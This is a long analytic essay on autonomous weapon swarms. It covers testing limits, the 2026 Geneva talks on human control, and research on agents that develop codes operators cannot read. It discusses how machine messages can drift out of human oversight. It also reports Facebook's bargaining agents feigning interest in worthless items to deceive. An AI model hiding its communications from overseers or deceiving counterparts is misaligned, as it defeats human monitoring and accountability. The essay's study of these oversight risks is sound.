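If messages may be unreadable, judging whether the weapons are safe depends almost entirely on testing. Suppose a group of drones completes 300 test missions without attacking anything it shouldn't. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be only about 5 percent (0.99 to the power of 300). Testers could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 percent, as long as real missions resembled the tests.

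An enemy has every reason to make battle conditions differ from test conditions. Suppose the drones always fail when one pattern of jamming garbles their messages, and this pattern occurs in one test mission in a thousand. The chance that 300 test missions would miss it is about 74 percent. The flaw would hardly matter in peacetime, but an enemy who discovered it could produce the same jamming in every battle, raising the failure rate from one mission in a thousand to nearly every mission.

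In *Known Unknowns* (2021), Holland Michel concludes that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in the real world as they did in development or testing. He told UNIDIR that their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This warning was about autonomous weapons in general, whether or not people can read their messages. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also warns that modern AI weapons may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions.

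Testers can respond by playing the enemy, jamming radios, painting decoys and feeding the drones false reports. Simulation lets them run many more missions than a test range would. But they can try only what they think of, and a simulated enemy behaves as its programmers expected. According to Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox*, AI systems often behave predictably in simulation but unexpectedly in the field, where they meet deception and changing surroundings.

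Mixed fleets need more testing. Eight kinds of vehicle can be combined in 255 ways, not counting how many of each kind are sent. A software update to one vehicle can also change the messages it sends, and so change how other vehicles behave even if their own software is the same. Engineers can check the update against the message format if there is a written one, but if the vehicles use a learned code, engineers may have to test the whole group again.

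The Pentagon's interest in battlefield results is understandable, because combat would provide realistic conditions that a test range lacks. But the systems would also make mistakes in combat, and some could kill civilians. Even a good record in one war is mainly evidence of how a system performs in that war's terrain and weather and against that enemy.

Test results are more useful when the commander knows what they cover. Kroll (2018), writing about algorithms in general, recommends that policies make public the assumptions and choices behind a system, and the grounds for judging it adequate, rather than demand an explanation of each behaviour. For a drone group, this might mean a certificate limited to daylight, open country and the kinds of jamming used in the tests. Kroll's position is close to the case for judging weapons by their behaviour, but Kroll rejects the idea that some systems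 must remain inscrutable. A certificate for a learned code that its own engineers could not describe would therefore be difficult to defend on Kroll's terms.

Hard limits on where drones may fly can keep an untested failure inside one area, but they give little protection to an ambulance in that area.

### What readable messages would add

Readable messages could reveal a problem before behaviour changes. Suppose vehicles ordered to hold position unless a threat crosses Line Bravo have started to count fishing boats as threats. A test of their behaviour would find nothing wrong until a boat approached. If one vehicle had messaged another "fishing boat, treat as threat", somebody could have corrected the rule hours earlier.

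That person would need to find the message among thousands of others. A filter could show the operator only the messages that add a new kind of object to the target list. Engineers can easily write such a filter for plain words or documented codes, but for a learned code they would first have to work out which signals mean "threat" and check that the meaning had not changed since. The warning would also have to arrive early enough, because an operator could hardly have read a message and acted on it in the last seconds of the California attack.

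After an accident, readable messages help investigators tell apart causes that look the same from outside. If a drone hits a bus, its camera software may have mistaken the bus for a truck, another drone may have sent the wrong coordinates, or the AI supervisor may have misread the commander's order. Each fault needs a different repair, and only some show up in the drone's flight path. Wood's argument supports keeping readable messages as evidence, since he values explanations most for troubleshooting.

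The evidence also matters for deciding who was responsible. Geopolitical Hub argues that responsibility cannot be meaningfully assessed if nobody can reconstruct why a system selected a target. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a commentary on military law, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. A supporter of testing could answer that a weapon discriminates if it reliably avoids civilians in trials, but trials support that conclusion only to the extent that they resemble the battle.

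Even investigators with days to spend on translation need a recording of the messages. An exploding drone destroys its own memory, and jamming may stop it from sending a copy back, so another vehicle would have to store them and survive.

With a complete recording, engineers could replay the mission in simulation, change one message at a time, and find the one that led to the attack, even if they couldn't read the code. But they would still have to work out what that message meant before they could predict when else the drones would send it.

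## The case for a binding treaty on human control

Careful testing and complete message logs protect civilians only if armed forces choose to use them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, leaving less to the discretion of armed forces. About 100 countries support adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press.

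Other counts differ because they measure different commitments. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the ICRC as saying that 163 states called for negotiations in a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved in October 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft then under discussion. Voting for a General Assembly resolution is easy for a government because it does not oblige the government to change its weapons.

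### What a commander has to foresee

Supporters base their main argument on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at military targets. Its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

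People have to make these judgements before the attack, so they need to know roughly what the weapon will do. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, when or where.

Suppose a commander sends ten drones to destroy enemy trucks in a valley over the next six hours. A truck that is alone on the road at dawn may be parked beside a market by noon. The commander has to weigh the civilian harm from all these possible strikes at once, without seeing any of them. A shorter time limit or a smaller area would make that harm easier to predict.

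The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because a weapon may not detect that the use of other objects has changed. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus was a lawful target only because of how people used it. Under the ICRC's rule, the drones in the Florida test could attack real tanks like those the inflatable ones imitated, but not an ordinary truck that the enemy had borrowed.

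The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is protected from attack, and the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations.

One objection is that the law has never required certainty. An artillery crew firing at a ridge does not know exactly where each shell will land or who is behind the ridge. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, the ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, which has a predictable trajectory. The difference is partly one of degree, but artillery crews can look up how widely their shells scatter, and a shell does not pick a different target in flight. The disagreement is therefore about how much uncertainty the law allows, and whether limits on time, area and target can reduce it enough. The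 ICRC accepts that they sometimes can, so it does not ask for a ban on every autonomous weapon.

Messages between the drones make the forecast harder still, because each drone also reacts to what the other nine report.

### Who would be responsible

Stop Killer Robots (2026) told governments in March that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. If an AI-supervised drone hits a bus full of civilians, a court cannot punish the drone. The commander can say nobody could have predicted the strike, and the programmers can say they wrote the software years earlier without knowing where it would be used.

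A commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will do is arguably responsible for the result, just as someone who fires blindly into a street is responsible for whoever gets hit. This argument is convincing when the danger was obvious, but less so when the weapon had passed its tests, military lawyers had approved it and the operator's screen showed nothing unusual. Many people then contributed to the attack, and perhaps none of them was careless enough to deserve punishment.

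The campaigners also argue that time is short. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked governments to allow one year to negotiate a treaty, before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. According to the Associated Press, activists say that drones that can strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely.

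### The case against new binding rules

Governments that oppose a treaty mostly argue that existing law already covers these weapons. Several set out their positions in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for a major conference in November. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. The delegate called human control important but said each state should decide what form it takes.

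Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons. This could be true of a weapon that recognised ambulances more reliably than a tired gunner, but Russia's delegate offered no evidence.

If each state chooses its own form of human control, one army could require a person to approve every strike, while another could have a person approve a plan in the morning and leave an AI supervisor in charge for the rest of the day. Both could say that humans were in control. Treaty supporters agree with Russia that the law applies to such weapons, but they think its general duties give engineers and commanders too little guidance.

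At the September meeting, the United States delegate praised the progress so far and did not reject a treaty outright, but said that experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when modified weapons need a new review. The delegate also said that the technology was changing fast and the experts had to keep up with it. The delegate proposed a mandate of several years, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe their own practice.

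Israel called the existing forum the most appropriate one and stressed that the work so far did not settle whether any future agreement would be binding. Its statement did not address the argument about foreseeable effects.

Türkiye was more explicit. In a United Nations transcript from 4 September, its delegate said that the talks should not be a step towards a binding instrument and that references to control should not mean constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

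Singapore shares the hope for binding rules, but it warned that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed outside it. Campaigners cannot easily avoid this problem, but waiting for those states to join lets them control the timetable. Norway argued that governments could resolve the remaining disagreements during negotiations, and the ICRC said that such disagreements should not be a reason for further delay.

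### How the Geneva talks work

Most of these governments want to keep the talks in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, with separate protocols for weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons would become another protocol. The Convention's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

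In 2023 the members asked a group of governmental experts to write a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text, because the elements could become part of binding law or optional guidelines. The group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, combined the members' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of talks.

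To establish which weapons the text covered, one version quoted by Sari (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as at least one weapon combined with "functionally integrated technological components". Together, they must be able to find, choose and attack a target without any action by the operator. On the last day of the talks, the chair explained that the latest version should be read as covering systems based on what they can do, whatever their designers intended. A company could not exempt its product by describing it as a tool for supervised use.

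The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as one formation that the attackers picked out themselves, from a class of targets. A system that chooses targets within a class remains in the category. Klare's example of an order to destroy every radar within certain coordinates would describe a class, whereas the four vehicles that an operator marked with Auterion's software would be a specific group.

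### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

*Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, December 2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase appealed as a compromise because it did not specify how much control a person needed or when. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea might need little supervision, while a drone over a town might need a great deal.

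The same flexibility could weaken the rule. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked governments whether "context-appropriate" meant people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects its target. If so, a commander who approves an AI supervisor's plan might meet the requirement even if the machines choose the targets an hour later.

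The outcome seems to allow this. Italy's delegate described the final report as allowing people to exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. Some delegates, including those of the United States and Norway, spoke of "control and human judgement", where "human" clearly describes the judgement but not necessarily the control. Türkiye stated for the record that neither term creates a legal standard beyond existing law.

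### How predictability and traceability dropped out of the final report

Another dispute concerned the terms "predictability", "reliability" and "traceability", which matter more for messages between machines. Stop Killer Robots argued that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without these properties.

Ireland's delegate later said that the chair's rolling text of 5 June recognised the need for all three. The ICRC welcomed paragraph 39(c) of the July draft, which required the weapons to operate in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way. The ICRC read this paragraph together with a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and considered that the two put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

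Governments argued over the paragraph in the final week. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate defended predictability and reliability as common sense because any responsible commander would want them. Mexico and Peru wanted to keep traceability and explainability as well. Australia and Singapore preferred to ask only that weapons be "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable, since no machine is perfectly predictable.

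The United Kingdom had doubts about the word "traceable". Its delegate said engineers call a system traceable if they can reconstruct its life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. The United Kingdom thought this was so close to explainability that the text could mention explainability alone.

Traceability and explainability are easier to tell apart in a group of drones. A complete log might show that drone 4 ordered drone 7 to attack, but not why. Software might later generate an explanation that sounds reasonable but that no log supports. An investigator would want both, but only traceability would require somebody to keep the messages.

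On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated another revision. According to a United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the disputed terms as agreed language in humanitarian law, but he kept the paragraph because it mattered to many others, and added clarifications. He also softened a related duty to ensure understanding, which he considered difficult to guarantee. States would now have to ensure only that people could understand. A manual in an office might satisfy this version even if the operator had no time to read it during an attack.

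The group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday, probably because the talks ran late. On Friday afternoon, the chair had proposed to "stop the clock" so that delegates could finish in the evening.

The disputed terms were removed in the last two days. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Brazil, Ireland and Norway all regretted that the report no longer mentioned predictability, reliability or traceability, and Cuba added explainability. Brazil said that every earlier version of the rolling text had contained the first three. Austria blamed a few unnamed delegations for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC also said that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support but was absent from the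 final text.

One related requirement remained. According to the chair, people must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

### Whether the report covers messages between machines

In his summary of the report, the chair mentioned the characterisation of the weapons, existing law, control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He did not mention communication between machines, and neither did any government or campaign group that spoke after him at that meeting.

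Some provisions might indirectly cover machine-to-machine messages that operators cannot understand. If an AI supervisor and its drones count as "functionally integrated" components, they could form a single weapon system under the characterisation, and the links between them would be part of it. States would then have to apply the report's other measures to the whole group, not just to each drone. But the characterisation only determines which systems the measures apply to, and does not require anyone to record or translate the messages.

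The duty to make effects understandable would not necessarily require readable messages either. An armed force could cite its drones' test results instead, and the report's wording does not rule that out.

Governments left out a requirement that a person authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets, an omission Norway regretted. That requirement would have come closer to covering messages that operators cannot understand. Suppose a commander has approved attacks on trucks, and one drone then tells the others to include buses. The drones would have to wait for a person's permission, whether the message was in English, a fixed code or a list of numbers. Software would need to detect the change to the target list and hold the attack, but nobody would need to read the message.

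This safeguard would still have gaps. The drones might keep "truck" on the list but gradually treat more vehicles as trucks, without changing any recorded setting. Governments would also have to agree on which changes were "material". France still listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission as a subject for future work.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group could only recommend its report. It was up to the Convention's Review Conference, which takes place every five years and met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, to decide what to do with it. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons.

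Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Drawing on reports by Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations continued talking informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. European diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules.

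Germany and France took positions in between. Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a binding protocol, and France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. The countries that wanted a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat said.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The conference president told the Swiss broadcaster RTS that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts can recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, but the mandate does not commit governments to one, and the consensus rule still applies.

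Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are reasonable. The experts previously had to write elements that might go into an instrument, and now they have to develop the instrument itself. But the governments that removed predictability and traceability from the September report can keep them out of the next text in the same way, and Russia or the United States can prevent that text from becoming binding.

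## Whether machines trained together invent codes that people cannot read

The silence about machine-to-machine messages at the end of the Geneva talks matters more if training tends to make such messages unreadable. Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly built programs that developed their own codes during training. Nearly all of these experiments used simple computer games, so they are better evidence of how such codes form than of how often weapons would use them.

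### How a code forms in a referential game

Much of this research uses some version of the referential game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969, according to Brandizzi (2023) in *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) describe a round of the game in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*. A sender sees an object and produces a message. A receiver reads the message and picks an object from a set of candidates. Both get a reward if the receiver picked the object that the sender saw.

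Suppose the objects are eight vehicles that differ in three yes-or-no features: whether they have tracks, are moving and are armed. The sender can transmit three bits, each 0 or 1, which gives eight possible messages. Before training, the messages mean nothing and the receiver picks the right vehicle about one time in eight. Sometimes the sender happens to send 101 for the parked tank and the receiver picks the parked tank. The reward makes both choices slightly more likely next time. After thousands of rounds, each vehicle has its own message, and the pairings depend largely on which lucky guesses came first.

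| Vehicle | A structured code | An arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked, moving, armed | 111 | 010 |
| Tracked, moving, unarmed | 110 | 101 |
| Tracked, parked, armed | 101 | 111 |
| Tracked, parked, unarmed | 100 | 001 |
| Wheeled, moving, armed | 011 | 100 |
| Wheeled, moving, unarmed | 010 | 000 |
| Wheeled, parked, armed | 001 | 011 |
| Wheeled, parked, unarmed | 000 | 110 |

Both codes in the table win every round. So does any code that gives each vehicle a different message, as long as the receiver has learned the same pairings. There are eight possible messages for the first vehicle, seven for the second and so on, which makes 8! = 40,320 perfect codes. Only 48 of them give each feature its own position in the message, as the structured code does. The three features can take the three positions in 3! = 6 orders, and a 1 in each position can mean yes or no, which gives 2³ = 8 variants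 of each order.

Of the 40,320 perfect codes, 48 are structured, or one in 840. All perfect codes earn the same reward, so the reward alone does not favour the structured ones. The real odds of getting a structured code may differ, because the design of the programs can make some codes easier to learn than others.

A person could decode the arbitrary code by watching the game for a while and writing down an eight-row table. This gets much harder as the number of features grows. With ten yes-or-no features, a structured code can be described with ten rules, but an arbitrary one requires a table of 1,024 entries, and knowing half the table does not help with the other half.

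### Agents that learned to signal with a single bit

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, were among the first to produce such codes with modern neural networks. They compared two ways of training. In the first, each agent learned by trial and error from the reward. In the second, the agents could send each other any number during training, and the software passed the receiver's error back through the message to adjust what the sender sent. After training, the software converted each number to a 0 or a 1.

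One of their tests was a riddle about prisoners. Each day a guard takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can flip the switch and can also announce that everyone has now visited the room. All the prisoners go free if the announcement is true and die if it is false. The switch is their only way to communicate.

With three prisoners, both methods found a perfect strategy within 5,000 games. Foerster and colleagues then sampled 1,000 games to work out what the switch meant. From the third day on, its position showed whether one or two prisoners had visited the room before. The task became much harder with four prisoners. Agents that learned by trial and error, each with its own network, did no better than agents that could not communicate. Training a single network and giving every agent a copy of it helped a great deal.

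In another test, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's digit. They could send one bit at a time, and only four bits arrived before the final guess. The agents trained by the second method learned a four-bit code for the digits. There are about 29 billion ways to give each of the ten digits its own pattern from the 16 four-bit patterns, so nobody could have guessed the code in advance. The researchers worked out the code from another 1,000 games because they knew which digit each agent had seen.

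These results encouraged the idea that agents might invent something close to human language if the task required it. Other teams reported codes that people could interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) disputed that idea in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. In their game, a questioner had to discover two features of an object that only the answerer could see. The 64 possible objects combined four colours, four shapes and four styles. The questioner sent two symbols, one at a time, and received one symbol in reply to each.

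Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on about 80 percent of the objects and tested them on the rest. They first gave each agent 64 symbols. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pairs of symbols, like the arbitrary code for vehicles. The agents made no mistakes on the objects they had trained on, but identified both features of an unfamiliar object only 25.6 percent of the time.

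The researchers then cut the vocabulary to three symbols for questions and 12 for answers, exactly enough to name each kind of feature and each of its values. The agents did not use the symbols that way, and the meaning of a reply depended on the question and on whether it came first or second. Success on unfamiliar objects rose only to 38.5 percent. A structured code appeared when the researchers allowed the answerer just four symbols and erased its memory between questions. In reply to a question about colour, for instance, the symbol 1 always meant blue. The agents then succeeded on 74.4 percent of unfamiliar objects.

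The test used only about 13 unfamiliar objects, but it is relevant to weapons because they often encounter unfamiliar things. The restrictions that made the code readable also made it work better in new situations, so an armed force would have a practical reason to prefer a structured code even if it did not care whether people could read it. But a narrow channel was not enough to produce a structured code, so weak radio links alone will not make drones' messages readable.

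### Facebook's negotiating agents

The best-known learned code developed from English. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, June 2017) describes agents that Facebook researchers trained to bargain over books, hats and balls. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and first trained a model to imitate them. The model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers then had one copy practise against another and rewarded it for the value of the items it won.

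When Lewis and colleagues let both copies of the model learn from this practice, the messages drifted away from human language. They therefore kept one copy fixed and trained only the other, adding a round of training to imitate people after every four rounds of training for reward. These precautions mostly worked. The trained agent averaged 7.1 points out of 10 against the original model, which averaged 4.2. A standard measure of how poorly a model predicts human sentences rose by about 7 percent, from 5.47 to 5.86, but Lewis and colleagues cautioned that this might reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

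Newspaper headlines were more frightening, such as the Telegraph's "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". Kahn (2026) recalls several of them in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, written during a similar scare about a social network for bots. Mike Lewis, the lead researcher, told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project had continued. The team did stop the experiments in which the agents misused English, because it wanted agents that could bargain with people, and a private shorthand was useless for that.

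Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, explained at the time that the agents had no reward for sticking to English. He compared their language to the shorthand that groups of people develop, in which repeating a word five times might mean wanting five of something. Kahn translates one of the odd sentences, "i i can i i i everything else", as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. This is plausible, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook Pulls the Plug as Two AIs Invent Their Own Language* said that nobody knew what the agents were saying, and quoted Batra's remark that no one is bilingual in AI and human languages. A reader could test Kahn's translation by checking whether the agent then claimed three items.

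The episode is good evidence that reward can make messages drift away from English within one training project, and that fairly simple measures can limit the drift. But the agents could still deceive in readable English. Some pretended to want a worthless item so that they could later give it up as a concession, a tactic no one had programmed.

### What readable messages cost

If unreadable messages work better, developers have a reason to accept them. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) measures how much performance agents lose when they are restricted to messages that are easier for people to use. The US Army, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded part of the work.

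In one task, up to ten cars that cannot see one another must communicate to avoid collisions as they cross a road junction. In the other, several predators search a grid for prey. Agents in the unrestricted version sent a list of freely varying numbers at every step. In the restricted version, they could send only messages from a small learned set, called prototypes. The researchers also set a budget for how often the agents could send messages and reduced their reward for departing from it.

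| Task | Free numbers, every step | Prototypes, every step | Prototypes, with a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy junction, success rate | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| Medium junction, success rate | 99.7% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| Small grid, average reward | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.07 |
| Large grid, average reward | 7.64 | 7.13 | 7.22 |

Karten and colleagues describe the loss as minimal or absent, which is fair for the easy junction. At the medium junction, failures rose from about 3 in 1,000 to 53 in 1,000, mostly because of the switch to prototypes. Training also took about two-thirds longer. The success rate fell by only five percentage points, but people in the cars would care more that failures became almost 18 times as common. The exact ratio is uncertain because the figures come from only three training runs.

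The researchers then put people into the teams. In the first study, a parent searched a nine-by-nine grid for a lost child, who could send one message about its location. A person played one role and an agent the other. Of the 76 people included in the analysis, half used prototypes, arranged on the screen so that neighbouring messages tended to mean neighbouring places, and half used unrelated symbols. The parent needed 12.74 steps on average with prototypes and 13.64 with symbols, a small but statistically significant improvement.

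Nearly all of the benefit came when the person played the child and sent the message. The difference was not statistically significant when the person played the parent and had to interpret the agent's message. An operator who monitors armed drones also has to interpret messages, so the study provides little evidence that prototypes would help that operator understand them.

In the second study, 126 people each drove one car at the junction among cars controlled by agents. A separate program, which the researchers called a ghost agent, converted each message into warning triangles on a map, so the participants did not read the code itself. The program could do this because the researchers had already worked out which places each prototype referred to. Many prototypes referred to several places, so the triangles showed only where another car was likely to be.

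People got their car through safely in 74.6 percent of trials when the agents sent messages at every step, and in 80.1 percent when the agents sent about half as many. Their reaction time also fell slightly, from 1.12 seconds to 0.98. When the agents sent only 30 percent as many messages, most of the safety gain remained, but people no longer reacted faster. Limiting messages may therefore slightly hurt a team of machines and still help a team that includes a person.

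The agents' messages at the junction also show why a dictionary of symbols would not be enough. The agents announced themselves on entering and later sent messages only at important moments, relying on the other cars to remember what had come before. They sent the same symbol whether they were about to move or brake. An observer who saw one message in isolation would have missed much of what it meant to the other cars.

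Machines that communicate in a language people can read may not always perform worse. *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, a 2025 paper, presents a speaker and a listener that learned to rescue simulated survivors while communicating in what the paper calls a human-understandable language. They saved 65 percent of survivors on average, compared with 34 percent for a baseline method. With one obstacle in the way, they saved 39 percent, compared with 32 percent for the baseline.

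### Translating a learned code

Engineers could translate a learned code for the operator and still keep its performance. The most direct way is to record many messages along with what the sender saw, as Foerster and colleagues did with the digits. Vanderplaetse and colleagues have automated part of this work. Their program groups messages by a feature of the object, such as its shape, and looks for positions in the message that stay the same within each group. It discards positions that are the same in every message, since those cannot distinguish anything.

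If applied to the vehicles, this method would quickly show that the structured code starts with 1 for every tracked vehicle. It would find no position in the arbitrary code that stays the same for all tracked vehicles, or for all vehicles that share any other single feature. The method also discards rare messages. When a sender used several messages for the same kind of image, Vanderplaetse and colleagues dropped any that made up less than 15 percent of the total, treating them as outliers. This is reasonable for describing a language, but in combat a message that appears once in a thousand missions could be the one that changes the target.

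In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated a learned code into English without any examples of messages paired with their meanings, which by their account nobody had done before. Their agents played the referential game with photographs, using six-symbol messages drawn from a set of 64 symbols, which allows about 69 billion messages. The researchers took a language model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further on the agents' messages and a separate collection of English photo captions. They then had the model translate back and forth between the two and correct its own errors.

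The translations usually named the main object or theme of the photograph but missed finer details. They scored between 6.1 and 9.2 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference, while a baseline with random messages scored less than 0.1. They did best when the photographs in each game came from different categories, and worst when they all came from one broad group, such as animals. Drones that have to tell a truck from a bus are closer to the second case. An operator who read a correct translation such as "vehicle on a road" would still not know whether to stop the attack.

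Levy and colleagues also found that each training run produced its own code, even when only the random starting values differed. A translator built for a drone's software might therefore fail after the manufacturer retrained that software. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) suggests handling larger codes by training a language model on the agents' whole stream of messages and then aligning it with human text. This is an untested idea for future work.

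All these methods assume that a message has one meaning to recover. *Successful Misunderstandings*, a 2025 paper on agents that coordinate without sharing an interpretation, points out that if the agents succeed at the task, most studies never check whether sender and receiver understand a message the same way. For example, one drone might send a signal when it sees a truck, while another has learned only that turning left after that signal earns reward. "Truck" and "turn left" would both be reasonable translations, and the operator would need to know both.

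### How much of this applies to weapons

Drone researchers have taken up these methods. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, a 2026 paper on drone swarms with unreliable links, cites Foerster and colleagues. *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment*, also from 2026, builds on related studies of agents that learn what to send and to whom. Such papers show that engineers consider learned communication relevant to drones, but not that armed forces use it.

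Drones can also learn how to behave without inventing a code. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of software that assigns tasks to drones, describes training methods that produce a learned policy for coordination. Such a policy can determine where each drone flies while the drones exchange only their positions, in a format that people designed. The survey also cites EGO-Swarm, a group of small quadrotors that flew autonomously among obstacles using local planning and a limited exchange of information. For swarms that use language models, it describes a move from raw lists of measurements to short messages that convey meaning, which should in principle be easier to read.

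The risk therefore depends mainly on what training can change. It can change almost everything about the messages if it shapes them from end to end, as it did for the agents with handwritten digits, but little if engineers fix both the format of a message and the rules for when a drone sends it.

A fixed format with learned use falls in between, as with the prisoners' light switch. Anyone could see which of its two fixed positions it was in, but training determined what they meant. Drones could do the same with a documented field. If a message includes a priority from 1 to 4, and training decides which number a drone sends, the drones might come to use 3 for "I have lost sight of the target", even though the manual defines 3 as a moderate priority.

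The Pentagon's plans make a fully learned code less attractive, because an orchestrator that has to direct vehicles of any make needs a common format. Agents that train separately end up with different codes, so a drone from one company could not decode messages from another company's drone unless both had trained together or engineers had built a converter. A learned code would suit a batch of identical munitions better, because one manufacturer can train them together in simulation and load the same network into all of them.

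Such a code would normally stop changing when training ended, which would give engineers time to study it before anyone used the weapon. Engineers would lose that advantage if the weapons kept learning in the field. Kahn thinks AI agents that learn continuously and have to cooperate with each other could well develop private ways of communicating that people would struggle to follow.

No fielded weapon is publicly known to use a learned code. Scout AI and Auterion do not mention one in their accounts of the California and Florida demonstrations. The lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, because manufacturers and armed forces seldom publish their message formats, and an outsider watching a swarm fly could not tell a learned code from an ordinary one.

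## Whether agents built on language models keep their messages readable

Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, so they write much as people do. Two agents built on them can cooperate in English from the start, unlike the game-playing programs that had to invent a code from nothing. Liu (2026) points out in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of ways to replace text between agents, that their English messages also serve as an audit log and help engineers find faults. Any AI supervisor that gives its vehicles tasks in words, as Fury does, could offer the same benefits.

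But the agents write in English only because their models learned to from training data. Developers can weaken this tendency by requiring shorter messages or by rewarding results regardless of wording. They can also skip words and feed one model's internal numbers directly into another.

### Shorter messages

When agents exchange text, the sender uses computing time to generate it one token at a time, and the receiver uses more to process it, so developers have a reason to shorten the messages. "Drone 2 has lost sight of the truck and is returning to base" might become "D2 lost trk, RTB". Soldiers abbreviate in the same way, and anyone who knows the abbreviations can read the short version.

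When prompted, agents built on language models can develop messages that people find hard to understand. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), agents that process both pictures and text played referential games, for example with a set of flags. When asked to, they developed variants of language that could be more efficient than ordinary language and that models often understood better than people did. Agents of similar design could also develop messages that outside observers found hard to interpret. The experiment shows what such agents can do on request, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do unprompted.

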